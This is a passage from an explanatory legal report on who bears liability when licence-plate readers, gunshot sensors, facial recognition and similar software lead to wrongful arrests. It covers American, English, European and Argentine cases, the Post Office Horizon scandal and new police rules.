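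A city with records like Roseville's would also find it hard to defend a policy of stopping cars on unconfirmed alerts. Plate readers leave much better evidence of a pattern than face searches do, because each alert can be checked against the plate in the photograph. That evidence could help a plaintiff prove the city's deliberate indifference under *Canton*.

### When the hot list itself is wrong

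A plate reader can read a plate correctly and still lead to a wrongful stop if the list it checks is wrong. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, reviewed at least 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018. Machines caused about a third of the errors. In the rest, officers had entered the wrong information or misread the system's output. The cases come from news reports and court records, so the true proportions may differ.

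In a typical case, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in one week in August 2026 because an alert linked her car to a Milwaukee homicide. Police there said a staff member should have cleared the alert days earlier but never did, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. Newell lost two jobs as a result and hired a lawyer, according to LEX 18's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026).

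The officers who stopped Newell could have taken both of the steps in *Green* and still have been wrong, because her plate matched one on the list of wanted cars. Whoever failed to remove it from the list was probably careless, but carelessness is not enough for liability under Section 1983.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar error in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants. Neighboring Dale County reported one, and officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within minutes, Dale County's clerk learned that the warrant had been recalled five months earlier and nobody had updated the computer.

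Herring wanted the evidence thrown out. The justices assumed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment but voted five to four to allow the evidence. The majority held that excluding evidence is meant to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent police misconduct and, in some circumstances, recurring or systemic negligence. One clerk's isolated mistake did not qualify. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the Court had already allowed evidence from an arrest caused by a court employee's error.

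Those rulings concern evidence in criminal trials, not damages, and an innocent driver has no evidence to exclude. But Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained in her dissent why a lawsuit may not help either. She wrote that the arresting officer would have qualified immunity, the department would not be liable for an employee's negligence, and it might be impossible to identify the employee who made the mistake.

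Newell could have a better claim over the second stop than the first if the police who kept the alert active knew about the first stop. The majority in *Herring* also left room for cases in which police are reckless about their records, and it noted that nobody had shown routine errors in Dale County's. There is evidence of routine errors in some hot lists. 404 Media reported that the Los Angeles police inspector general's findings suggest such false stops are very common. In Oak Park, Illinois, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts in a typical period.

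How much someone can recover for a bad record depends heavily on who kept it. State negligence law doesn't require proof of anything worse than carelessness, but Wisconsin generally limits such claims against a city to $50,000. Private companies have no such limit. Tyler Technologies has paid over faulty court records in Tennessee, and the rental company Hertz agreed in 2022 to pay about $168 million to customers who said its theft reports had led to their arrests.

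### Michael Williams and the gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, a microphone system made by SoundThinking, reports where and when it detected gunfire, but not who fired. Chicago police used one of its alerts against Michael Williams, then 65. He had been giving a 25-year-old neighbor a ride during the unrest of May 31, 2020, when a bullet killed the young man. Williams said someone had shot into the car through an open window, but police decided that he had fired from inside it.

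ShotSpotter's contract with Chicago police warned that the system could not generally be relied on to detect shots inside vehicles, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. The Associated Press reported that prosecutors still treated the recorded audio as critical evidence. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 for lack of evidence.

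A year later Williams sued the city, its police superintendent and individual officers in a *Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (2022). He did not sue SoundThinking. A company spokesperson told WTTW News that the company had contacted prosecutors on its own initiative to say the audio did not support their theory. That would be a good defense for a vendor, and it also suggests that calling the company before the arrest could have changed the case. Police had time to call, because they arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert, a point SoundThinking (2026) stressed in its own statement.

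Chicago resolved the suit in 2026 by paying $500,000 through an offer of judgment. This procedure pressures plaintiffs to accept because those who refuse and then win less than the offer must pay the costs incurred after it. Under *Marek v. Chesny* (1985), they also cannot recover lawyers' fees for that later work in a civil rights case. The judgment contains no finding that the city was responsible, so it gives future plaintiffs no more precedent than a settlement would.

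Michael Williams received about $60 for each hour he spent in jail, while Robert Williams received $10,000 an hour in Detroit. Chicago had more grounds to contest the claim, because Michael Williams was in the car when the victim was shot. Officers could not have cleared him at a glance, and his lawyers would have had to prove that officers understood the sensors' limits and ignored them. Chicago also agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who said police had stopped them improperly because of ShotSpotter alerts.

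### A bag of chips and a borrowed account

Weapon detection software looks for guns in camera footage. In October 2025, the system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student holding a bag of chips, as possibly armed. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. The school system's security staff had already reviewed and canceled the alert, but the principal did not realize this and asked for help from the school's police officer, who called the local police.

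Someone had checked the image, which was as easy as reading a plate, but the result did not reach the people who acted. That would make a claim against the responding officers harder to win than Green's. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a gun does not by itself justify stopping and searching someone, but here the report came from a principal. The school system would be a more natural defendant. Omnilert, the software's maker, said the process had worked as intended, much as Tyler said of its court records.

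Phone location data is harder to check. Police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for murder in December 2018 after Google's records placed a device signed in to his account near the shooting. Video also showed a car like his. He spent six days in jail before police released him and began to suspect his mother's former boyfriend, who had sometimes used Molina's car. Molina sued the city for $1.5 million.

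The records showed where a device had been, not who was carrying it. To find that out, police had to ask who else used his accounts, phones and car. Officers who skip those questions can argue, as the detective in Woodruff's case did, that the law did not require them to look further.

Police had found Molina through the location data, so his apparent presence near the shooting could not also confirm that they had the right man.

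## How do other countries assign the blame?

In England and Wales, someone whom police wrongly arrest normally sues the chief constable, who heads the force and is liable for unlawful arrests that officers make on duty. English law has no qualified immunity, so the claimant does not need an earlier case with similar facts. The claimant also does not have to prove a policy, custom or failure to train, as someone suing an American city must.

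But English police need less evidence to make an arrest, so a claim that faces none of the American obstacles can still fail. The amounts of the known payments for false matches are either secret or probably small. Britain's largest payout for harm done by faulty software compensates people harmed by the Post Office's accounting system. Taxpayers have funded it, and the software's maker has contributed nothing.

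### Suing a chief constable

False imprisonment in English law means detaining someone without legal justification. Once the claimant shows that police detained him, the police must prove that the arrest was lawful. They usually arrest without a warrant, so they can seldom rely on a magistrate's approval. They must show that the arresting officer had reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offense and to think an arrest was necessary, for example to allow a prompt investigation.

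An honest mistake about the law is no defense. In *R v Governor of Brockhill Prison, ex parte Evans* (2000), a prison governor had calculated Michelle Evans's release date the way court rulings then required. A later ruling changed the method, which meant she had been held 59 days too long. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the governor liable, and she received £5,000. An American official in the same position would almost certainly have had qualified immunity, because the law at the time supported the calculation.

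Reasonable suspicion is easier to establish than probable cause, which makes it harder for claimants to win. In *Castorina v Chief Constable of Surrey* (1988), police arrested a woman with no criminal record over a burglary at a company that had dismissed her. The Court of Appeal found the arrest lawful even though officers could have asked more questions first. Porcha Woodruff's complaint that the detective never visited her house would therefore have been no more successful in England.

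Alain Vizcay Osorio can argue that a Kentucky detective guessed between two men returned by the software, but his suit might have done worse in England. In *Cumming v Chief Constable of Northumbria* (2003), the Court of Appeal accepted that police could reasonably suspect each of several people even when only one of them might be guilty. However, the people in that case had all had the opportunity to commit the crime, and a face search does not show opportunity.

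### Two arrests after a database search

South Wales Police have paid damages to a Black man they arrested after a member of the public reported a stalker and supplied a picture. An officer ran the picture through the force's software, which ranked the man 32nd with a score of 37.3%, when 70% was considered a reasonable level. The operator still named him as a possible match, according to *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, an account by his barrister's chambers, One Pump Court.

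Officers handcuffed him, searched his home and car, and downloaded data from his devices. They also ran immigration checks on him, though he is British. About 13 hours into his detention, his solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and immediately realised that it showed someone else.

Police accepted his settlement offer for an undisclosed amount in late November 2025. The offer included aggravated damages, which compensate for especially humiliating treatment. It cited the racial aspects of the arrest and the force's breach of its own facial recognition policies, and the breach helped him ask for more money.

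The second man, Alvi Choudhury, is still seeking damages. Police arrested the 26-year-old software engineer for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes on January 8, 2026, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton, 100 miles away. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. Police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2 a.m. According to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he has a beard, while the suspect looked about 18 and had no facial hair.

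Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, apologized for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said officers had compared the images themselves after the software produced the match. That check has the same weakness as the photo comparisons in the American cases.

His claim also shows how English law can favor police when two forces are involved. Thames Valley asked for the arrest, and Hampshire Police carried it out. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1996), the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion, but that a briefing from colleagues can supply them. If the Hampshire officer received a convincing briefing, the arrest may have been lawful even though the briefing was wrong.

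American law is better for the claimant on this point, because under *Whiteley v. Warden* a convincing briefing does not make a baseless arrest lawful. But Choudhury's lawyers can also argue that police did not need to arrest a man with a known address and no convictions, because they could have invited him to an interview.

A third arrest led to a court appearance. According to Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026), London police held a roofer for 24 hours after live cameras misidentified him. The police statement in GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*, which names him as Mr. McMahon, refers instead to a search of stored images. Both accounts could be right if an earlier search had wrongly put his face on the list that the cameras checked. Neither mentions compensation.

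Police inspectors found in November 2026 that the problem went beyond a few arrests. Their report covered retrospective facial recognition (RFR), a search using a stored image. They reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Such ignorance does not protect an English chief constable from liability as it can protect an American officer, because an English court decides for itself whether the grounds for suspicion were reasonable.

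An easier claim may still bring only a small award. In 1997, the Court of Appeal suggested awarding about £500 for the first hour of false imprisonment and £3,000 for a full day, before any aggravated damages. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the basic award for 13 hours would be in the thousands of pounds, compared with the $300,000 that Detroit paid Robert Williams for 30 hours. Claimants who lose in England also usually owe much of the other side's legal costs, which discourages uncertain claims.

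As in the United States, the public usually pays in the end. But a secret settlement harms the next claimant less in England, because claimants there do not need an earlier ruling on facial recognition.

### Four claims from one arrest

Choudhury's claim against Thames Valley rests on four grounds, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

| Ground | What it requires | Whose conduct matters most |
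|---|---|---|
| False imprisonment | Police detained him and cannot justify it | The arresting officer |
| Data protection | The force mishandled his personal data, and this harmed him | The force that held or used the data |
| Privacy, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Police interfered with his private life without a proper legal basis or good enough reason | The public authority |
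| Equality Act 2010 | Police treated him worse because of his race, or used a practice that unjustifiably disadvantaged people of his race | The public authority |

The data protection claim may cover a mistake that the false imprisonment claim does not. Police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him in Portsmouth. They took no further action against him but kept the picture. If they should have deleted it, he can argue that the second arrest began with the unlawful storage of his photograph rather than with the software selecting him.

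Britain's biometrics commissioner, William Webster, raised concerns in December 2024 about police keeping and using pictures of people who had not been charged. Inspectors reported in 2026 that forces still held custody images they should have deleted. The data protection regulator found improvements but said that compliance "remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

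A force found to have broken these rules must pay for the resulting damage, including distress, unless it proves it was not responsible. The claimant need not show that anyone acted deliberately or recklessly. A regulator's report that a force keeps poor records would be useful evidence, but the claimant would still have to connect them to his own arrest.

Unusually strong statistics support the equality claim. Wilding and Booth reported that UK police use an algorithm from the German company Cognitec for about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million police photographs. Research for the Home Office, the interior ministry, found that at certain settings the algorithm returned false positives for 5.5% of Black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces.

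Suppose police ran 2,000 searches for people who were not in the database. At those rates, about 80 searches would return a wrong face if all the suspects were Asian, and about one would if they were all white:

2,000 × 4.0% = 80

2,000 × 0.04% = 0.8

Police may use different settings, and the figures cannot show that bias caused any particular match. But Thames Valley told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". A claimant can use that admission to argue that the force's practice disadvantaged Asian people, without proving that any officer meant to discriminate. In the US, by contrast, a constitutional discrimination claim requires proof of a discriminatory purpose under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), and a software error rate does not prove one.

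The force's likely defence, that human checks make the practice fair overall, is weak if officers noticed little more than the suspect's ethnicity, as Choudhury's solicitor believes. Gould (2026) points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the reviewing officers also ignored the four years between the stored photograph and the burglary.

### Challenging the policy instead of the arrest

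British courts can also examine a police force's use of facial recognition through judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body has acted within its powers. A claimant can bring a case without having been arrested. Judicial review is mainly meant to correct the policy, so claimants seldom receive much money.

Ed Bridges brought the first successful challenge to police use of live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist. South Wales Police had used it on crowds in Cardiff and had probably scanned his face. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) reports that the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in August 2020. The force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also assessed the privacy risks inadequately and failed in its duty to consider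 equality, according to Tomlinson's *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2020).

The equality ruling is the most relevant to blame. South Wales Police had not checked whether the software was biased, and the manufacturer, for commercial reasons, would not disclose the details of its training data. The judges found the company's position understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. A force that buys a product it cannot examine therefore takes on a legal risk. The police had no such duty in the American cases, where the vendor's trade secrets mostly hindered the plaintiff.

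Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, challenged London's Metropolitan Police after cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched him to a watchlist image of his brother in February 2024. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after 30 minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*.

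Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, lost their High Court challenge to police use of live facial recognition in April 2026. According to the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the force's policy allowed the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, at protected sites and events, or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be. The policy also set rules for watchlists and required senior approval. The judges held that it limited officers' discretion enough to meet human rights law.

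The ruling did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully, because he challenged a policy that the force adopted seven months after they stopped him. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had breached their equality duty, an argument that helped Bridges win. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reported that the claimants planned to appeal, and no outcome appears to be public.

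A clear policy thus protects a British force from a challenge to its whole system, but not from a claim over one arrest.

### The Post Office and its accounting software

Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls. In many cases no money was missing. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, had errors that could make a branch's accounts look short.

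Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, often made up the difference with their own money. About 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In England and Wales the Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so the alleged victim also investigated the supposed crime, held the evidence and decided whom to charge.

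A group of 555 people sued the Post Office and settled for £57.75 million, but only about £12 million was left for them after legal and funding costs. Days after the settlement, in December 2019, a judge ruled that Horizon had not been "remotely" robust for much of its life, according to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee. The government later set up a scheme to pay the claimants more.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without a hearing in each case. Finding and reviewing every file would have taken years, and many victims no longer trusted the courts.

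### How the law presumed the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because lawyers found it burdensome, especially for large networks. The older common-law presumption that machines work properly then applied.

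The defense can rebut the presumption by producing some evidence that the computer was unreliable, and the prosecution must then prove that the record is sound. But a sub-postmaster saw only the screens and printouts in one branch, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs that could have shown a fault. A sub-postmaster who needed those logs to challenge the presumption first had to persuade a court that they mattered.

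The Post Office sued Lee Castleton for about £26,000 that its Horizon software showed as missing from his branch in Bridlington. Castleton represented himself, and in 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. He went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs. Seema Misra blamed the software at her criminal trial in 2010, but her lawyers could not get all the records they had asked for. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

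A presumption of this kind has a sensible purpose, because without it prosecutors would waste a great deal of time proving that every phone, till and clock was working. The presumption is safer for devices tested for the purpose than for a huge accounting system that changes with every update.

It also confuses general reliability with the reliability of one result. Suppose that 14,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and that the software produces a false shortfall once in every 10,000 times:

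14,000 × 52 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 73

If the software were right 99.99% of the time, an invented figure, it would still make about 73 innocent people a year look like thieves. Prosecutors look only at the branches with shortfalls, so the thousands of correct accounts are little help in judging whether a particular shortfall is real. Searching a large face database creates the same problem.

Defenders of the presumption can fairly say that the Post Office's secrecy did more damage than the presumption did. A prosecutor has to disclose evidence that might help the accused, and disclosing a known bug would have been enough to put Horizon's reliability in dispute. In *Hamilton*, the judges found serious failures of investigation and disclosure. They wrote that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a certain loss.

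The legal presumption that computers are reliable and the Post Office's silence about Horizon's faults reinforced each other. If prosecutors had first had to show that Horizon was reliable, the Post Office would have gained nothing by staying silent. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

Changing the rule about whether a computer was faulty would help less with facial recognition than one might expect. British police treat a match as a lead, so it seldom reaches a jury. The rule would also miss cases where the software returns an innocent look-alike, because the software may be working as designed.

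### Taxpayers have paid, and Fujitsu has not

By the end of July 2026, about £1.67 billion had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The money comes from the government, which owns the Post Office. About £387 million of it went through the two schemes for people with overturned convictions. Most of the rest went to people who had lost money, a business or their reputation without being convicted.

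A Horizon victim with a quashed conviction can choose a fixed payment of £600,000 or ask for a full assessment. They do not have to prove that anyone acted deliberately or identify the bug that caused the false shortfall. No scheme like this exists for people wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Horizon victims got theirs only after two decades, a major lawsuit and intense public anger.

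Fujitsu has accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute but has not said how much. Paul Patterson, one of its British directors, told MPs in January 2026 that Horizon had always had bugs and that Fujitsu staff could get into branch accounts remotely. According to the hearing's transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said a document from August 2006 made Fujitsu responsible for fixing defects and liable for losses that errors caused. The document dates from four months before Castleton's trial. Patterson said he did not know whether anyone had disclosed the problems to sub-postmasters for their defense.

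Fujitsu had set aside nothing in its accounts for compensation and refused to make an interim payment. Patterson wanted to wait for the public inquiry's full report, and he noted that police were investigating 54 people. Since May 2024, the government had extended Fujitsu contracts worth about £500 million. Fujitsu says it has stopped bidding for new government business and that ministers asked for the extensions.

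In March the committee said that Fujitsu had "yet to contribute a penny", as Nation.Cymru's *MPs criticise Fujitsu for not contributing ‘a penny’ to Post Office redress* (2026) reported. The company is helping to pay for a five-year program of meetings and support for victims, which began in May, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarizes parliamentary papers. In July a minister replied to the committee that Fujitsu should make a substantial contribution, and that the amount would depend on the inquiry's next report (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*, 2026).

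The next report will deal with who was at fault. The inquiry's first volume found that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, The Independent). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams (2026), wrote in July's *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes. He must first warn the people and companies he plans to criticize and consider their replies. An inquiry cannot order anyone to pay.

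Fujitsu's position differs from that of Tyler Technologies, the American court-software maker, mainly because of whom the victims sued. People who were wrongly jailed sued Tyler itself, but the 555 sub-postmasters sued only the Post Office, because their contracts were with it and not with Fujitsu. Generous public compensation then reduced their need to sue anyone else. This helped the victims but left the government to recover the money from Fujitsu, which is waiting to hear how much blame it deserves.

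### When the software finds the right person

The European Court of Human Rights has held Russia liable for using facial recognition even though it identified the right man. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his protest online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without giving notice.

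In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. It found that using a technology as intrusive as facial recognition against a peaceful protester served no pressing social need, and that Russian law did not adequately limit its use. The ruling did not depend on whether the facial recognition matches were correct.

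Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, and Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges accepted his account because police had found him quickly and the government neither denied using the technology nor offered another explanation. That approach would have helped Kimberlee Williams, whose lawyers still cannot find out who ran the search that sent her to jail.

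The court hears cases only against states, so it did not have to decide which officer was to blame or what that officer knew. It ordered Russia to pay him €9,800, plus costs. He will probably never receive the money, because Russia had already left the Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's newer judgments. Britain is still bound by the same convention, and its judges must take *Glukhin* into account.

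In Buenos Aires, a wrongful arrest also resulted from an error in the list, not in the software. Police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at a train station in July 2019 after the city's live cameras matched him to a national list of fugitives. They held him for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, some 600 kilometers away. The wanted man was another Guillermo Ibarrola, and someone had entered the wrong identity number in the record. Similar errors happen with license plate readers when police forget to clear a plate from the hot list.

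An American court would probably reject a Section 1983 claim over such a clerical error. Argentine law generally lets an injured person claim against the state for a public service that worked badly, without identifying the employee at fault.

A local digital rights group challenged the camera system, and in September 2022 Judge Elena Liberatori ruled that the city had unconstitutionally put it into operation without the oversight its own law required. Court-ordered checks also indicated that the city had requested identity data on millions of people, although the fugitive list held only tens of thousands. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023 and kept the system off until the city met conditions that included testing it for discrimination. The case was about the system, not Ibarrola's arrest, so he received no compensation from it.

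## Do new laws and police rules say who is liable?

American lawmakers and police departments have written many rules on what officers may do with a facial recognition match, but nearly all leave liability for violations to the older law of false arrest. No federal law limits police use of facial recognition. More than 20 states restrict either police use or the mass scraping of biometric data such as face images, according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation (2026).

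The rules differ most in what follows from a breach.

| Rule | Central requirement | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's state model policy, 2023 | A match "merely serves as an investigative lead" | Nothing stated |
| A template for Kentucky cities, 2025 | A match "does not establish probable cause" | Internal discipline or criminal charges |
| Indiana statute, 2025 | No lineup after a match without "other evidence" | The accused can use the breach to attack the witness's identification |
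| Maryland statute, 2024 | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause | A judge should refuse the warrant |
| Portland, Oregon, ordinance on businesses | No facial recognition in places open to the public | The injured person can sue the business for damages |

### Kentucky's written policies

Under a Kentucky law, KRS 61.9305, a police agency must have a policy before it uses facial recognition and must send that policy to the state's Justice and Public Safety Cabinet. The Cabinet's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023) is a template agencies can copy. Under it, two trained examiners compare the faces, a supervisor agrees or disagrees in writing, and the detective must find other evidence that the person committed the crime.

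The model ends with a notice that the law does not require agencies to adopt it, and it contains no penalty. It requires software to meet a minimum accuracy standard for every demographic group but leaves the percentage blank. It also requires agencies to keep the best candidate's picture and a summary of the results, so a file on Alain Vizcay Osorio kept under the model might not have included a picture of the other man the search returned.

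The Kentucky League of Cities, which represents the state's city governments, publishes a different template. Its *Facial Recognition* (2025) opens with a disclaimer that the policy is for internal use only and "should not be construed as creating a higher duty of care" in civil claims against employees. Under an earlier version, *Facial Recognition* (2023), a breach could lead only to administrative discipline. The 2025 version adds criminal charges but still leaves out lawsuits. A firm called the Legal & Liability Risk Management Institute holds the copyright.

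The city template omits the supervisor's written verdict. It also lists eyewitness identification among the ways to corroborate a match, so a detective could follow it fully and still repeat what Detroit police did to Porcha Woodruff. It does add a useful database check on whether the suspect was dead or in custody at the time of the crime. That might have cleared Harvey Murphy, whose lawyers say he was in a California jail when the Houston store was robbed.

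There is a reasonable argument for the disclaimer. If a city expects plaintiffs to quote its rules in court, it has a reason to write weaker ones, and the public is better off with strict rules that don't entitle anyone to damages than with lax rules.

The disclaimer probably protects officers less than its wording suggests. Judges decide what evidence a jury hears, and a police department cannot change that with a notice at the top of a policy. The notice also deals with the duty of care, which matters in a negligence suit, but a plaintiff in a Section 1983 suit would use the policy to show what the officer knew.

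### What breaking a policy means in court

The Supreme Court does not treat police regulations as part of the Constitution. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington, D.C., made a traffic stop that their department's regulations did not allow. The justices declined to base their decision on the regulations, because the meaning of the Fourth Amendment would then vary from city to city.

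The same is true of state statutes. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for driving on a suspended license, although state law called for a summons. The Supreme Court held the arrest constitutional because the officers had probable cause. An officer who breaks Indiana's or Maryland's facial recognition law therefore does not owe damages under Section 1983 for that reason alone. Under *Davis v. Scherer* (1984), an officer also does not lose qualified immunity merely by breaking a clear regulation.

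A broken rule can still be strong evidence. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), Alabama prison guards had handcuffed Larry Hope to a hitching post for about seven hours in the sun. A prison regulation required guards to keep a log and offer water and bathroom breaks, but they often ignored it. The Court denied them immunity, mainly because of earlier court decisions, but also reasoned that guards who flouted the regulation knew they were doing wrong. Osorio can make a similar argument because his complaint cites a Florence police policy that treats a match as only a lead.

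A permissive policy has the opposite effect. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), officers brought journalists into a family's home while looking for a fugitive. The Court found that this violated the Fourth Amendment but granted the officers immunity, partly because a US Marshals Service policy allowed such ride-alongs.

A police department that accepted automated matches as identifications would help its officers' defense but expose the city to liability. A policy of treating matches only as leads weakens the officers' defense and gives the city some legal protection. The city gets that protection even if nobody enforces the policy, unless the injured person can prove a custom of ignoring it.

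### Indiana's rule on lineups

An Indiana law addresses the problem that defeated Woodruff's case. Governor Mike Braun signed it in May 2025, and it took effect that July, according to Indiana Courts (2025). The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who have used the technology to identify a suspect from holding a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person. Detroit police would probably have broken this rule, because before the lineup only the facial recognition search pointed to Woodruff.

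The law bars the lineup but not the arrest, so a detective who skips the lineup and requests a warrant based on the match alone does not break it. Osorio says that is roughly what happened to him.

A committee also loosened the original bill's wording, which required a basis "independent of" the technology, to require evidence "in addition to" it, according to the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025). The difference could matter for someone like Kimberlee Williams, whose convictions for writing bad checks were additional evidence but perhaps not independent of the search.

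The penalty for breaching the lineup procedure is mild. Under the enacted text, the Indiana Code's *Lineup procedures; alternative lineup procedures* (2025), a breach is only "admissible to support a claim of eyewitness misidentification". The accused can tell a jury about it, but that doesn't help someone whose charges end before trial. By contrast, according to a February 2025 summary by Indiana Courts, a breach might lead a judge to suppress the identification. The final law also lacks the committee version's requirement that the person running the lineup not know who the suspect is. Sanford (2025), in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, an article for the Innocence Project, which backed the law, calls this a notable omission.

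### Rules for the judge who signs the warrant

Maryland and Washington State do not allow a facial recognition match to be the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, also requires additional evidence that police obtained independently, and it keeps the search results out of criminal trials.

A rule against arresting someone on the "sole basis" of a software match doesn't settle whether a match and a lineup identification together are enough. Maryland requires independent evidence, which gives the accused a better argument that they are not enough, because the software helped to build the lineup the witness picks from. But a judge can apply either rule only if the officer mentions the search, and the detective in Kimberlee Williams's case did not mention it.

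New Jersey may also adopt a rule on warrants. According to *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026), lawmakers took up facial recognition and arrest warrants in October 2026. ID Tech reported the next month that a committee was advancing a bill to limit the use of face matches in warrants. Such a law would help wrongly arrested people most if it also required officers to disclose the search.

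Two other New Jersey bills would impose no limits yet. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) describes A-759, which would have the attorney general study police use of facial recognition and recommend a statewide policy, and A-3076, a similar bill on artificial intelligence. The attorney general's office was already considering the subject in March 2022, when 26 organizations sent it *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey* (2022). In New York, an Assembly bill on facial recognition and probable cause is in committee, according to *Relates to the use of facial recognition and biometric information* (Smith & Moses).

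### Bans

Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis have passed facial recognition bans, according to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the website of Ban the Scan, a coalition that wants New York to do the same. A ban does not necessarily help someone whom police arrest in violation of it. Under San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, a person affected by a violation can ask a court to order the city to comply, but cannot claim damages.

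Portland's ordinance on private businesses is much stronger. Someone injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 for each day it lasts, whichever is greater. If Nevada had such a law, Killinger could have sued the Peppermill for using the software at all, without arguing over whether its guards had reasonable grounds to detain him.

A New Jersey bill would have created a similar right against the police, but only for facial recognition on body camera footage. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, a plaintiff who won could have recovered actual damages, an additional $100 per violation or $1,000, whichever was greater, and lawyers' fees. Officers would have risked retraining, suspension or dismissal. The 2022 version, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 365* (2022), died without becoming law. It would have done little for wrongly arrested people, since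 none of the documented arrests is known to have begun with body camera footage.

Democrats in Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill on September 25, 2026. It would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make federal grants to states depend on matching state bans, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). The threat of losing grants could push states to act, but the bill would not compensate anyone wrongfully arrested.

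### Police duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the decision to arrest more directly than most American rules do. Article 26 bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a facial recognition search of recorded images. That rule would prohibit an arrest based on a match alone, but it might allow one based on a match and a lineup, because "solely" raises the same difficulty as "sole basis" does in Maryland and Washington.

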